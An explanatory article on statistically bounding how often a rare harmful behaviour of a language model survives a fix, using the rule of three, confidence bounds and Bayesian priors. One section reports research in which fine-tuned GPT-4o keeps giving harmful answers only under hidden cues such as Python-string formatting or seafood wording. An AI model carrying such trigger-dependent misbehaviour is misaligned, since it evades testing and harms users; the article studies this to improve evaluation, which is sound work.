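# Estimating how often a rare AI failure remains after a fix, from a limited number of tests

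## What is the residual failure rate after a fix?

A large language model is a program that produces text in response to written requests. Developers regularly find a model doing something it should not, such as writing code with a security hole or explaining how to make a poison. They usually respond with a behavioural fix, which is a change to the model, most often further training, meant to stop that particular bad behaviour. The residual failure rate is the probability that a random request from a real user still produces the bad behaviour after the fix.

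Developers have to estimate the residual failure rate by running the fixed model on hundreds or thousands of test inputs and counting the failures. After a good fix, the count is often zero. Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz (2026) give two published examples in *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs*. One study found no misgrading by an OpenAI model in 2,800 runs, and OpenAI's safety document for GPT-6 Astra reports one kind of misconduct in 0.0% of samples. The paper comments on such results that "zero is not a rate". Tests of this size usually can't distinguish a model that fails once in 50,000 requests from one that never fails.

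### Why one input can fail today and pass tomorrow

Language models write answers in tokens, which are words or parts of words. At each step the model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, and the software draws one at random. A setting called temperature controls the draw. At temperature 1 the software uses the model's probabilities unchanged, and at temperature 0 it always takes the most likely token, which should make the answer the same every time.

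A model run at temperature 0 often gives different answers to the same prompt. Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* sent a model the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature 0 and got 80 different answers. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 placed Feynman's birth in "Queens, New York" and 8 in "New York City". The answers differed because the server handles requests in batches, and the size of a batch affects the order in which the chip adds rounded numbers. This can slightly change a sum, which can change which token scores highest.

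Randomness can make a model refuse a dangerous request in one run and comply with it in the next. According to *The Instability of Safety* (2025), a safety test that takes a single answer per prompt therefore misclassifies 7.6% of prompts.

It makes little sense to ask whether an input "fails", because the software samples its answers at random. Each input instead has an elicitation probability, which is the probability that a fixed input x produces the bad behaviour in a sampled answer. The term comes from *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025). This probability, written p(x), is the share of answers that would count as failures if one could sample answers to x forever. The grader is the person, program or model that decides whether an output is a failure.

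Many elicitation probabilities are small but not zero. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) gave five safety-trained models 313 harmful requests from a standard benchmark. Llama-3.1-8B answered 1.6% of the requests harmfully when it gave one answer to each, always choosing the most likely token. When the researchers sampled 10,000 answers per request at temperature 1, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74.0% of them. For Olmo-3-7B, the figure rose from 0.3% to 17.9%.

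Some of that jump could come from the grader, which was itself a model. Even if every answer were harmless, a grader that wrongly flagged one in 10,000 would mark about 63% of requests as having a harmful answer. The same grader produced a much lower figure for Olmo, which suggests that its error rate is lower than that, at least on Olmo's answers.

### Four quantities that are easy to confuse

Real requests come from a deployment distribution, the population of everything users will send, with common requests weighted more heavily than odd ones. The residual failure rate r is the average elicitation probability over that population:

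r = E[p(x)], with x a random request from the deployment distribution.

If 90% of requests have an elicitation probability of zero and the other 10% have a probability of 1 in 100,000, then r is 0.1 × 0.00001, or one in a million. *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024) uses a special case of this definition. It always takes the most likely token and treats the model as deterministic, so p(x) is either 0 or 1 and the rate is the share of inputs that fail.

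The expected number of failures in n requests is

n × r.

The expected number of failures is the failure rate times the number of uses, even if failures arrive in clusters, and it can be far above 1. It is the natural quantity to use when each failure does limited harm and the harms add up, as with bugs in generated code.

For some behaviours a single occurrence is already too many. Alignment Research Center's *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks* uses the example of an engineering assistant that must never suggest building a doomsday device. There the relevant quantity is the aggregate risk, the probability of at least one failure across n requests. For requests with elicitation probabilities p₁ to pₙ, and one independently sampled answer to each, Jones and colleagues write it as

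1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) … (1 − pₙ).

Each bracket is the chance that one request does not fail, and their product is the chance that none of them do. If the n requests are independent random draws from the deployment distribution, the chance of at least one failure, averaged over possible sets of requests, is 1 − (1 − r)ⁿ, which is very close to 1 − e^(−nr) for small r.

People sometimes confuse the expected number of failures with the aggregate risk, which is the probability of at least one failure. In a footnote, Angell and colleagues consider a million requests a day, each with a one-in-a-million probability of failure, and approximate the aggregate risk, 1 − (1 − r)ⁿ, as nr, which is 1. The expected number is one failure a day, but the probability of at least one failure on a given day is only about 63%. About 37% of days have no failures, and days with two or more bring the average up to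 one. The approximation works only when nr is well below 1.

Last comes the worst-query risk, the highest elicitation probability among the n requests:

max(p₁, p₂, …, pₙ).

It matters when somebody can find the worst request and send it again, or post it online for others to use.

The average failure rate alone is not enough, because two models with the same average can fail in different ways. For example, hypothetical Model A has a 1 in 1,000 chance of failing on any given input, while hypothetical Model B always fails on one input in 1,000 and never on the rest. Each would average one failure per 1,000 random requests.

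| | Model A (rare failure on every input) | Model B (certain failure on a few inputs) |
|---|---|---|
| Average rate | 0.001 | 0.001 |
| Expected number of failures | 1 | 1 |
| Aggregate risk | 63% | 63% |
| Worst-query risk | 0.001 | 1 if a failing input turns up (63% chance), otherwise 0 |

Three of the four rows are the same for both models, but the products are very different. A user who sends model A any request 1,000 times has a 63% chance of getting at least one failure. With model B, a request that doesn't fail the first time never will, so repeating it makes no difference. Model B's developer can also look for the specific inputs that fail and repair them, while no single input stands out in model A. Real models can behave much like model A. Jones and colleagues found cases in which the aggregate risk was high although no individual query had a high elicitation probability.

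### Ten thousand tests, one billion requests

Suppose a developer trains a model to stop some bad behaviour. The developer then runs 10,000 out-of-distribution tests, with inputs unlike those used to train the fix, and sees no failures. The model then handles one billion requests.

A billion requests is a realistic number. TechRound reports that ChatGPT alone received more than 2.5 billion prompts a day in 2025, a figure OpenAI confirmed. At that rate, a billion requests arrive in under ten hours. Ten thousand tests is a fairly large number for an evaluation, since Jones and colleagues put the usual size of an evaluation set at hundreds to thousands of queries.

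If the tests are independent, the grader makes no mistakes, and the failure rate r is the same in the tests as in deployment, then the chance of seeing no failures in 10,000 tests is (1 − r)^10,000. All three assumptions are doubtful.

| True residual failure rate | Chance that all 10,000 tests are clean | Expected failures in one billion requests |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.005% | 1,000,000 |
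| 1 in 10,000 | 37% | 100,000 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 90% | 10,000 |
| 1 in a million | 99% | 1,000 |
| 1 in a billion | 99.999% | 1 |

A model with a failure rate of 1 in a million would almost certainly pass the test, and it would then fail about 1,000 times. The clean test is strong evidence against a rate of 1 in 1,000, but it barely helps distinguish among the bottom three rows, where the expected damage differs by a factor of 10,000.

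Engineers often express such rates in nines. In *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability*, Kim, Gu and colleagues (2026) compare a model that is right 99.9% of the time with one that is right 99.999% of the time, and note that measuring such rare failures by plain sampling takes an impractically large number of runs. Over a billion requests, the first model would fail a million times and the second 10,000 times.

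A larger test can detect rarer behaviours, but it can still miss the rarest ones. OpenAI has regenerated answers to about 100,000 publicly available conversations, ten times as many as in the test here. A test of that size has a 95% chance of detecting a behaviour at least once if its true rate is roughly 0.003%. It would still miss a behaviour with a rate of one in a million about nine times out of ten.

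### Two ways a fix can work

Suppose the model failed on 1% of requests before the fix and fails on one in a million afterwards. Training could have caused this drop in two ways. It may have lowered the elicitation probability of every input, leaving a small chance of failure on each. Or it may have eliminated failures on most kinds of input that used to fail but left one kind, making up a millionth of all requests, that still fails every time. Most real fixes probably do some of both.

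Reichherzer and colleagues used a single prompt to measure a fix that lowers the probability of a failure. They asked Qwen3-8B, a small open model, to write a line of code that compares two secret codes without leaking information through its running time. The model occasionally wrote an unsafe comparison, and further training made this rarer. A test of 2,000 runs typically showed no failures either before or after that training, so it could not establish that the fix had any effect. Detecting the difference took a few hundred thousand runs in total.

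*Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) gives evidence that failures can survive a fix on particular kinds of input. The researchers trained GPT-4o on insecure code, which is known to make models give harmful or hostile answers on subjects unrelated to code. They then tried to repair the model with 10,000 examples of helpful and harmless conversation. Bad answers almost disappeared on the standard test questions, but they were about ten times as common, at 0.41%, when the researchers added an instruction to format the answer as a Python string, which resembles the original coding data. The original GPT-4o gave no bad answers.

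In another experiment, the team mixed harmful and harmless data. They trained GPT-4o on recipes, 20% of which were for fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient and the rest for ordinary food. The model gave no bad answers to general questions, but it gave them 1.4% to 8.7% of the time on three questions reworded to mention the sea, fishing or seafood. These percentages are rough because the team sampled only 100 answers per question, but the difference is unlikely to be due to chance. Unlike most developers, the researchers knew which cue to try because they had built the training data.

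A test with no failures cannot show which of the two has happened. In the running example, both versions of the fix have a residual failure rate of one in a million, and each has a 99% chance of passing 10,000 random tests. If the test set contains no inputs of the odd kind, the developer could run every input a million times and still see no failure. *Training ML Models with Predictable Failures* (Schwarzer and Niekum, 2026) treats this as a separate case, in which the deployment set contains a rare mode with a high failure rate that the evaluation set misses.

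The difference appears when usage changes. Suppose a popular app starts sending requests in the odd format, raising their share from one in a million to one in 10,000. The model that always fails on that format goes from 1,000 failures per billion requests to 100,000, while the model whose failures are spread evenly stays at 1,000.

### Routes to an estimate

The simplest method uses only the number of tests: after n independent tests without a failure, the 95% upper confidence bound on the failure rate is about 3/n, which here is 0.03%. A developer may also be able to argue for a lower figure from what is already known about the fix. Better test inputs help too. OpenAI now replays past conversations with a new model before release, and *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026) presents this method as a forecast that developers can check against what users later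 encounter. Jones and colleagues use the inputs most likely to elicit a failure to extrapolate to much larger numbers of requests. Angell and colleagues use importance sampling, drawing answers from a deliberately unsafe version of the model, which fails often, and reweighting them to estimate the original rate. Reichherzer and colleagues also start from a version that fails often, and follow the trend in the failure rate back to the fixed model. In the most ambitious approach, Wu and Hilton, and more recently Parulekar and Liu in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026), try to do without failing examples. They model the numbers inside a small network and calculate how often those numbers would combine to produce the unwanted output, for probabilities between one in 100,000 and one in a billion.

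## What does a count of zero or almost zero rule out?

Zero failures in 10,000 tests almost rules out a failure rate of 1 in 1,000, but a rate of 1 in a million is still possible. Statisticians set the cutoff by deciding how improbable zero failures must be under a given rate before they reject that rate. They usually choose 5%.

Like the running example, the calculation assumes that the tests are independent, the grader makes no mistakes and the failure rate is the same in deployment as in the tests. If any of these assumptions is wrong, the true rate can be higher than the calculated bound.

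### The rule of three

If p is the failure rate, n tests all pass with probability (1 − p)ⁿ, which shrinks as p grows. The 95% upper confidence bound is the value of p at which this probability has fallen to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05.

Taking the nth root of both sides gives the exact bound:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

Taking natural logarithms instead gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −2.996. For small p, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so np is about 2.996, and

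p ≈ 3/n.

This is the rule of three. It works well even for a small number of tests. With 20 tests, the rule gives 15%, while the exact formula gives 14%. The 3 comes from using 95% confidence. For 99% confidence it becomes 4.6, so ruling out the same failure rate takes about 50% more tests.

The rule comes from medicine, where researchers often have to report that a treatment has harmed nobody so far. Hammad, Davis and Afsar (2024), in *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, trace its first discussion in the medical literature to 1975. It became widely known through Hanley and Lippman-Hand's 1983 article *If Nothing Goes Wrong, Is Everything All Right?* in the Journal of the American Medical Association. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, applied the rule to published series of keyhole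 operations. No series reported a major blood vessel injury that led to death or the loss of a limb. The upper bounds on the rate of such injuries still ranged from 0.4% to 12% of operations, because some of the series were very small.

Some AI researchers now report an upper bound when they find no failures. *Natural-Language to SysMLv2 Translation via Conformance-Driven Iterative Refinement* (2026) tested a system that turns written descriptions into formal engineering models. The system had no failures in 604 cases, and the paper gives an upper bound of about 0.5% on the failure rate, but only for the mixture of cases tested. The same arithmetic gives a bound of about 0.11% for the 2,800 runs in which an OpenAI model never misgraded.

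### One, two or three failures

Clopper and Pearson published a method in 1934 that works for any number of failures. After k failures, the upper bound is the rate at which a test would have a 5% chance of producing k failures or fewer. For one failure, that means solving

(1 − p)ⁿ + np(1 − p)ⁿ⁻¹ = 0.05,

where the first term is the chance of no failures and the second is the chance of exactly one. A computer can solve this for any n. When n is large and failures are rare, the answer is very close to a constant divided by n. Particle Data Group's *Statistics* (2026), a reference text for physicists, lists the constants.

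| Failures in n tests | 95% upper confidence bound | Bound after 10,000 tests | Expected failures in one billion requests at that bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.00/n | 3.0 in 10,000 | 300,000 |
| 1 | 4.74/n | 4.7 in 10,000 | 474,000 |
| 2 | 6.30/n | 6.3 in 10,000 | 630,000 |
| 3 | 7.75/n | 7.8 in 10,000 | 775,000 |

So the 10,000 clean tests in the running example are compatible with up to about 300,000 failures in a billion requests.

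A single failure raises the upper bound by little more than half, but it proves that the rate is not zero, so the fix is incomplete. It also gives the developer an example to study. The same physics tables give a 95% lower bound of 0.051/n after one failure, which in the running example is about 5 in a million, or roughly 5,000 failures in a billion requests.

### How many clean tests a target needs

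Solving the same equation for n gives the number of clean tests needed to bring the bound down to a target rate p:

n = ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p) ≈ 3/p.

| Bound wanted | Tests needed with no failures | Tests needed with one failure |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 | about 4,740 |
| 1 in a million | about 3 million | about 4.7 million |
| 1 in a billion | about 3 billion | about 4.7 billion |

Many existing test sets are too small for even the first row. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) reviewed eight widely used sets of test prompts for AI safety, and the largest had 2,100 prompts. Zero failures on all 2,100 would give an upper bound on the failure rate of 0.14%, or about one in 700. The last row requires more tests than the number of prompts ChatGPT received in a day in 2025.

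After n tests with no failures, the bound on the expected number of failures in N requests is 3N/n. If the test is as large as the deployment, the bound is three failures. A smaller test gives a higher bound, so counting failures alone can't certify a model that will handle a billion requests.

Running only the minimum number of tests is also risky for a developer with a good model. If the target is 1 failure in 1,000 requests and the model's true rate is 1 in 10,000, the model has a 26% chance of failing at least once in 2,995 tests. If the developer instead plans 4,740 tests and decides beforehand to accept one failure, the same model passes about 92% of the time. A model that fails once in 1,000 requests would pass under either plan only 5% of the time.

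### What 95% confidence means

The 95% means that if a developer repeated the whole test many times on the same model, with fresh inputs each time, the calculated bound would be at or above the true rate in at least 95% of the repetitions.

With 10,000 tests, the lowest upper bound the procedure can give is 3 in 10,000, so the bound is never too low if the true rate is 1 in 10,000. If the true rate is 4 in 10,000, the bound is too low only when the tests find no failures, which happens 1.8% of the time. The chance that the bound is too low reaches 5% when the true rate is just above 3 in 10,000. The Particle Data Group explains that counts can only be whole numbers, so for many true rates the procedure is right more than 95% of the time.

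The bound is an upper limit, not an estimate of the likely rate. Ten thousand clean tests give a bound of 300,000 failures in a billion requests. They do not suggest that the model will fail that often, since a model that bad would have failed three times in the test on average. Hammad and colleagues describe a similar problem in medicine, where regulatory guidance uses the rule of three to assign frequencies to some side effects reported only after a drug goes on sale. This can make an effect look more common than it is.

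Treating the bound as an estimate can even be reckless. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems* (Winkler, Smith and Fryback, 2002) discusses Smith's newborn daughter, the first baby to test positive in an experimental screening programme for rare metabolic disorders. About 13,000 babies had correctly tested negative before her. Using the upper bound, 3/13,000, as the false-alarm rate looks cautious, but it would have put her chance of having the disorder below 2%, making a real illness easier to dismiss. Using the observed rate of zero would have put that chance at 100%. Adding what experts knew about the test gave about 5%.

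A count of zero doesn't mean a rate of zero. Some of the confusion comes from the usual formula for a margin of error, which multiplies the observed rate by one minus that rate and so gives a margin of zero when there are no failures. A report might then state the rate as "0% ± 0%". *SignalCount* (2026), which describes a system for estimating how many records in a database match a description, avoids this by giving an upper limit whenever a sample contains no matches. Rounding can also hide failures. A developer who sees four failures in 10,000 tests can truthfully write 0.0%, so a published rate needs the number of failures and the number of tests beside it.

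The probability that the true rate lies below the bound depends on what one knew before the test, though people also tend to say it is 95%. Suppose a company makes 1,000 fixes, of which 900 leave a failure rate of 4 in 10,000 and 100 remove the behaviour completely. The company runs 10,000 tests on each. About 16 of the 900 poor fixes show no failures by luck, as do all 100 good ones. The company reports a bound of 3 in 10,000 for all 116, but the true rate is higher for 16 of them, or 14%. The procedure still meets its 95% guarantee, because the bound was too low for only 16 of the 1,000 fixes.

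If instead only 100 of the 1,000 fixes were poor, about two of them would pass, and the bound would be wrong for roughly 0.2% of the clean results. The test is the same in both cases, and only the company's record of making good fixes differs. The 95% reading is right for someone who initially thought every failure rate from 0 to 100% was equally likely, which is a strange belief about a model that has just been trained against the behaviour.

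### Did the fix change anything?

A developer often knows how frequent the behaviour was before the fix. Suppose it occurred in 1% of cases, and the fixed model passes all 300 tests. If the fix had done nothing, the chance of that result would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%, so 300 clean tests barely rule out a fix that had no effect.

Clean tests are even weaker evidence of how much the failure rate fell. A fix that only halved the rate, from 1% to 0.5%, would pass the same test 22% of the time. Showing at 95% confidence that the rate has fallen at least tenfold takes about 3,000 clean tests, and showing that it has fallen to one in a million takes about 3 million.

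The comparison gets harder when the behaviour was already rare. Hanley and Lippman-Hand gave the example of a dye injected before a scan. The old dye caused a serious reaction in 15 of every 10,000 patients, and a new one had caused none in 167. The upper bound on the new dye's risk is 1.8%, which is twelve times the known risk of the old one. Even with the old dye, there would be a 78% chance of seeing no serious reactions in 167 patients. Showing that the new dye was any safer would take about 2,000 patients without a serious reaction.

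Safety tests for AI models have the same problem. Kaur writes that safety reports most commonly claim a 50% reduction, and gives the example of a 520-prompt test. A model that fails on 0.1% of prompts has a 59% chance of passing all 520. Halving its failure rate raises that chance to 77%, so a test with no failures does little to show whether the rate was halved.

The earlier rate may itself be based on only a few failures. In *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed*, Quigley, Revie and Dawson describe a hospital that had two complications in 500 feeding tube insertions. It then began checking each tube with an X-ray, and had no complications in the next 125 insertions. The rule of three gives an upper bound of 2.4%, well above the old rate of 0.4%. Quigley and colleagues prefer to estimate the rate after n trials with no failures as 2/(5n). This gives 0.32% here, which they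 take as a sign that the X-rays helped.

That conclusion is hard to accept. Even if the X-rays made no difference, there was a 64% chance that both complications would fall among the first 500 of the 625 insertions. The formula would also give a figure below 0.4% after any run of more than 100 insertions without complications, and at the old rate a run of 100 has a 67% chance of having none.

The same reasoning gives a quick check for AI tests. Suppose a developer runs equally large tests before and after a fix, and sees k failures before it and none after. If the fix did nothing, each failure was equally likely to turn up in either test, so the chance that all of them turned up in the first is 1 in 2ᵏ. This chance falls below 5% only if there were at least five failures before the fix. With two or three, the lack of failures in the second test could easily be luck. Kaur calculates that a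 developer needs about 3,679 prompts for each version of the model to have an 80% chance of detecting a drop in the failure rate from 1% to 0.5%.

### Bounds on several behaviours at once

Developers usually test for many bad behaviours. Suppose a developer runs n tests for each of 20 behaviours and sees no failures. Each bound of 3/n comes from a procedure that can be wrong up to 5% of the time. If the errors are independent, the chance that at least one of the 20 bounds is too low can be as high as 64%.

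The standard remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5% among the bounds. Each of the 20 gets 0.25%, and the equation becomes

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.0025.

The natural logarithm of 0.0025 is about −6, so each bound is about 6/n. With 10,000 clean tests per behaviour, the developer can say with 95% confidence that all 20 rates are below 6 in 10,000. For each behaviour, that allows up to 600,000 failures in a billion requests.

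The correction works even if the errors are related, because the chance that at least one bound is wrong can't exceed the sum of their separate chances. It also requires fairly few extra examples. *ShiftGuard* (2026), a study of when to trust an image classifier, divided its 5% among 315 bounds. To bound an error rate at 5%, it then needed 171 clean examples, where a single bound would have needed 59. The developer can also divide the 5% unequally, as long as the shares are set in advance. Giving half of it to the most dangerous of 20 behaviours lowers that behaviour's bound to 3.7/n and raises the other 19 only to 6.6/n.

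A developer can keep the bound of 3/n for all 20 behaviours by agreeing beforehand to claim nothing if any test fails. If any behaviour had a failure rate above 3/n, the chance of passing all of its own tests would be below 5%, so the chance of passing the full set would be too. But a single failure, even on a minor behaviour, would leave the developer unable to claim a bound for any of the 20.

*Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues, 2026) applies an all-or-nothing rule of this kind to dangerous tasks that require an AI agent to complete several steps in order. In one example, the task has four steps, and the agent has failed all ten attempts at each. Ten failures are weak evidence about a single step, since the 95% upper bound on the agent's success rate is still 26%, but the agent has to succeed at all four steps to complete the task.

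If every failed step sends the agent back to the start, the 40 results show with 97.5% confidence that the agent has at most a 1% chance of finishing the task within 169 attempts at individual steps. If the agent keeps its progress after a failure, the same limit holds for only 10 attempts. Both figures assume that no step is easier in deployment than in the test, which the test does not check.

Testing repeated attempts at a fix creates the same problem as testing multiple behaviours. Suppose a developer keeps training new versions of a fix until one passes 10,000 new tests without a failure. If every version has a true failure rate of 3 in 10,000, each has a 5% chance of passing, and the chance that at least one of 20 versions passes is 64%. A developer who plans for up to 20 versions should therefore use 6/n as the upper limit on the failure rate of whichever one passes.

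## Can prior knowledge about the fix support a stronger claim?

The company with 1,000 fixes could work out how often its bounds were wrong because it knew how many of its fixes were poor. A developer with a single fix has no such count, but can start from a belief about how good the fix is. This belief, which Bayesian statisticians call a prior, gives every possible failure rate a probability before the test. The developer multiplies each probability by the chance that a model with that failure rate would pass all the tests, then rescales the products so they add up to 1. The rescaled values are the posterior, the probability of each failure rate given that the model passed every test.

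The arithmetic is easy. Choosing the prior is hard, because after a test with no failures the choice can matter more than the test.

### Two versions of knowing nothing

The simplest choice is the uniform prior, which treats all failure rates from 0 to 100% as equally likely. After s failures in n tests, it puts the probability that the next request fails at

(s + 1)/(n + 2).

This is the rule of succession, which Pierre-Simon Laplace introduced in the 18th century. It adds two imaginary tests to the real ones, one that passes and one that fails. After 10,000 tests without a failure, it gives an estimated failure rate of 1 in 10,002, or about 100,000 expected failures in a billion requests.

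Laplace applied the rule to the sunrise. For someone who knows only that the sun has risen every day for 5,000 years, the rule gives odds of about 1.8 million to one that it will rise again. Laplace added that anyone who understood why the sun rises should be far more confident. Similarly, a developer who knows why a model used to fail may have reason to be more confident in a fix than the test results alone would justify.

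The uniform prior also gives the chance that the next m requests are all clean. For a known failure rate p that chance is (1 − p)ᵐ, and averaging it over the posterior gives

(n + 1)/(n + m + 1).

Suppose every failure rate from 0 to 1 is considered equally likely before testing. After 10,000 tests without a failure, the chance that the next billion uses will also be free of failures is 10,001/1,000,010,001, or about 1 in 100,000. The chance that the next 10,000 uses will be free of failures is about 50%.

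Breitung and Maes (2015), in *Estimating Event Probabilities using Zero Failure Data*, start from a claim that the joints of a Canadian gas pipeline were absolutely safe because none had ever failed. They recommend the uniform prior because, averaged over all possible rates, its intervals contain the true rate as often as they should and are shorter than those of rival methods. But that average gives a failure rate of 70% as much weight as one near zero, which is the same assumption the uniform prior makes. The comparison is therefore of little use to someone who expects failures to be rare.

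The main alternative is the Jeffreys prior, which is proportional to 1/√(p(1 − p)) and so puts more weight on rates near 0 and 100%. Its advantage is that it gives the same conclusions whether one describes failures by their rate, their odds or the logarithm of either. Some forecasts of how deployed models will behave use it to avoid estimates of exactly zero.

After n clean tests, the Jeffreys prior gives an expected failure rate of 1/(2n + 2), about half the rate under the uniform prior. The chance that the next m requests are all clean is then roughly √(n/(n + m)). With 10,000 clean tests and a billion further requests, that chance is 0.3%, about 300 times what the uniform prior gives.

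The disagreement is so large because a billion clean requests are likely only if the failure rate is around one in a billion or less, and 10,000 tests provide almost no information about rates that low. Before any tests, the uniform prior gives a one-in-a-million chance that the rate is below one in a million. After the clean tests, that chance is 1% under the uniform prior and 11% under the Jeffreys prior.

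### Giving "the fix is complete" a probability

Both priors give zero probability to a failure rate of exactly zero, so no number of clean tests could convince someone who uses them that a fix is complete. The statistician Dennis Lindley advised against giving zero probability to anything that logic doesn't rule out. He called this Cromwell's rule, after Oliver Cromwell's plea to the Church of Scotland to think it possible that it was mistaken.

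Suppose the developer instead gives "the fix is complete" a probability of 50%. A complete fix passes every test, so how strongly the clean tests support it depends on how likely an incomplete fix was to fail at least one. The developer therefore has to specify how often the failure might still occur if the fix is incomplete.

| Failure rate if the fix is incomplete | Probability that the fix is complete after 10,000 clean tests | Expected failures in one billion requests |
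|---|---|---|
| Anything from 0 to 100%, equally likely | 99.99% | 10 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 99.995% | 45 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 73% | 27,000 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 52.5% | 4,750 |
| 1 in a million | 50.25% | 500 |

In the top row, the fix is almost certainly complete, and a run of a billion requests would almost certainly be clean. Without the 50% belief, the same uniform prior gave that run a 1 in 100,000 chance. In the bottom row, the developer has learned almost nothing from the tests.

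The bottom row is closer to how fixes go wrong. Under the uniform prior, an incomplete fix has a 99% chance of a failure rate above 1 in 100 requests, and a developer would usually notice a rate that high before the formal test began. Software engineers have long observed that frequent faults show up first, so the faults that survive repeated repairs tend to be rare. In a study of large IBM products, about a third of the faults each caused a failure only once every 5,000 years of running time.

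### How software engineers met the problem

Aircraft makers faced this problem decades before AI developers did. Regulators wanted the chance of catastrophic failure in critical flight systems to be below about one in a billion per hour, and engineers had to ask whether any test could show that a system met that limit.

In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), Butler and Finelli considered a program with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. One copy would run for more than a million years on average before it failed. Even with 10,000 copies running at once, the first failure would take 114 years on average.

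Butler and Finelli at NASA also asked whether a record of successful repairs could replace some of the testing. In one experiment, a program failed on 98% of inputs after programmers removed one bug and on 0.08% after they removed six. If that trend continued, removing 23 bugs would bring the program up to the standard for aircraft. But failures would be so rare by then that finding the 23rd bug would take about 340,000 years.

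They found an exception for programs that receive few inputs. If a program receives one input a month in use, and testing an input takes a tenth of a second, 16 days of testing would be enough. Sufficient testing is also feasible for an AI model that answers a few thousand requests a year, but not for a popular chatbot.

Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, treated the problem in Bayesian terms. For an observer with no useful prior knowledge, a program that has run for 1,000 hours without failing has a 50% chance of running another 1,000. The observer could reach a stronger conclusion only by starting with a stronger belief. In one of their examples, a 1,000-hour test raises the observer's probability that the program will run for a million hours without failure from 46% to only 50%.

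The argument became more widely known when it was applied to driverless cars. In the United States, human driving led to 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 RAND report by Kalra and Paddock, calculated that driverless cars would have to cover 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that their death rate was no higher than the human one. Google's test cars had driven 1.3 million miles by 2015, and a hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would need 12.5 years to cover the full distance.

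The time needed depends on the size of the fleet. Kalra (2016), in *With Driverless Cars, How Safe Is Safe Enough?*, noted that 10,000 cars could drive the same distance in six weeks, and called widespread deployment the true test. A chatbot with a billion requests a day produces evidence much faster, but its users bear the consequences of any failures, and the developer learns from them only if somebody notices.

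### Taking the worst prior

A developer may have good reason to say "I am 90% sure that the failure rate after the fix is at most one in a million" without being able to justify a probability for every possible failure rate. Conservative Bayesian inference, which Bishop, Strigini, Zhao and colleagues developed for safety-critical software, needs only the belief that the developer can defend. The method considers every prior consistent with that belief and reports the least favourable posterior result.

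Zhao, Robu and colleagues (2019), in *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing*, proved what the worst prior looks like. Suppose the developer has confidence θ that the failure rate is at most ε, and wants to claim that it is at most some larger figure p. After a clean test, the worst prior puts all of θ exactly at ε and the rest just above p. This makes the good model as likely as possible to fail the test and the bad model as likely as possible to pass it. After n clean tests, the developer's confidence in the claim is at least

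θ(1 − ε)ⁿ / [θ(1 − ε)ⁿ + (1 − θ)(1 − p)ⁿ].

Take the running example, with ε at one in a million and θ at 90%. To test the claim that the rate is at most 1 in 10,000, put p at that value. A model at ε passes all 10,000 tests 99% of the time, and a model just above p passes 36.8% of the time. The confidence is therefore

0.9 × 0.99 / (0.9 × 0.99 + 0.1 × 0.368) = 96%.

Clean tests alone could not support that claim, since the rule of three gives an upper bound of 3 in 10,000 on the failure rate. The next table gives the smallest p that reaches 95% confidence for different starting beliefs.

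| Belief before the test that the rate is at most one in a million | Limit at 95% confidence after 10,000 clean tests | Expected failures in one billion requests at that limit |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 5.2 in 10,000 | 515,000 |
| 50% | 3.0 in 10,000 | 295,000 |
| 90% | 0.76 in 10,000 | 76,000 |

A 50% belief gives almost exactly the same limit as the rule of three, so a developer needs to be considerably more confident than that to benefit. Even the 90% belief lowers the limit only by a factor of four. Zhao and colleagues found the same pattern for cars. Claiming that the cars were at least as safe as human drivers would take 69 million miles without a death with a 90% prior belief that they were 100 times safer, and 476 million with a 10% belief.

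The method never supports a claim below ε, however many tests the model passes, because the worst prior always sets the good model's failure rate at exactly ε. Claims just above ε require many tests. At 90% belief, showing that the rate is at most 1.1 in a million would take about 7.5 million clean tests. The rule of three would require only 2.7 million, so a developer in that position may as well ignore the belief and use that rule instead.

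A single failure weakens a claim far more when the claim rests on a prior belief than when it rests on test counts alone. In Zhao and colleagues' calculations, showing a particular death rate after one death takes 1.15 billion miles with a uniform prior and 3.88 billion with the conservative method and a 90% belief. The conservative method uses the worst prior consistent with that belief. After a death, this prior assigns the 90% to cars that are almost perfect, which would hardly ever have had one. A developer who has relied on a fix being complete faces the same problem after one confirmed failure.

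*Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness* (Rushby, Littlewood and Strigini, 2014) applies the same worst-case reasoning to a belief that software has no faults at all. The chance of no failure in any number of future uses is at least the probability that the software has no faults, and passing tests can raise that minimum. If a developer starts with a 50% belief that the fix is complete, 10,000 tests without a failure raise the minimum chance of no failure in the next 10,000 requests to 83%. The minimum is 60% for the next 100,000 requests and falls back to 50% for the next billion, because an incomplete fix could have a failure rate low enough to pass the tests but high enough to fail in use.

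Rushby and colleagues think this explains why regulators can reasonably approve a new aircraft after only about a thousand test flights. Approval only has to cover the first few months of flights by a small fleet, which then provide evidence for the next stage. An AI developer could release a fix in the same way, with each stage handling about as many requests as the model has already handled without failure. With a 50% prior belief that the fix is complete, the chance of getting through each stage without a failure would be at least 83%. Going from 10,000 requests to a billion would take about 17 stages.

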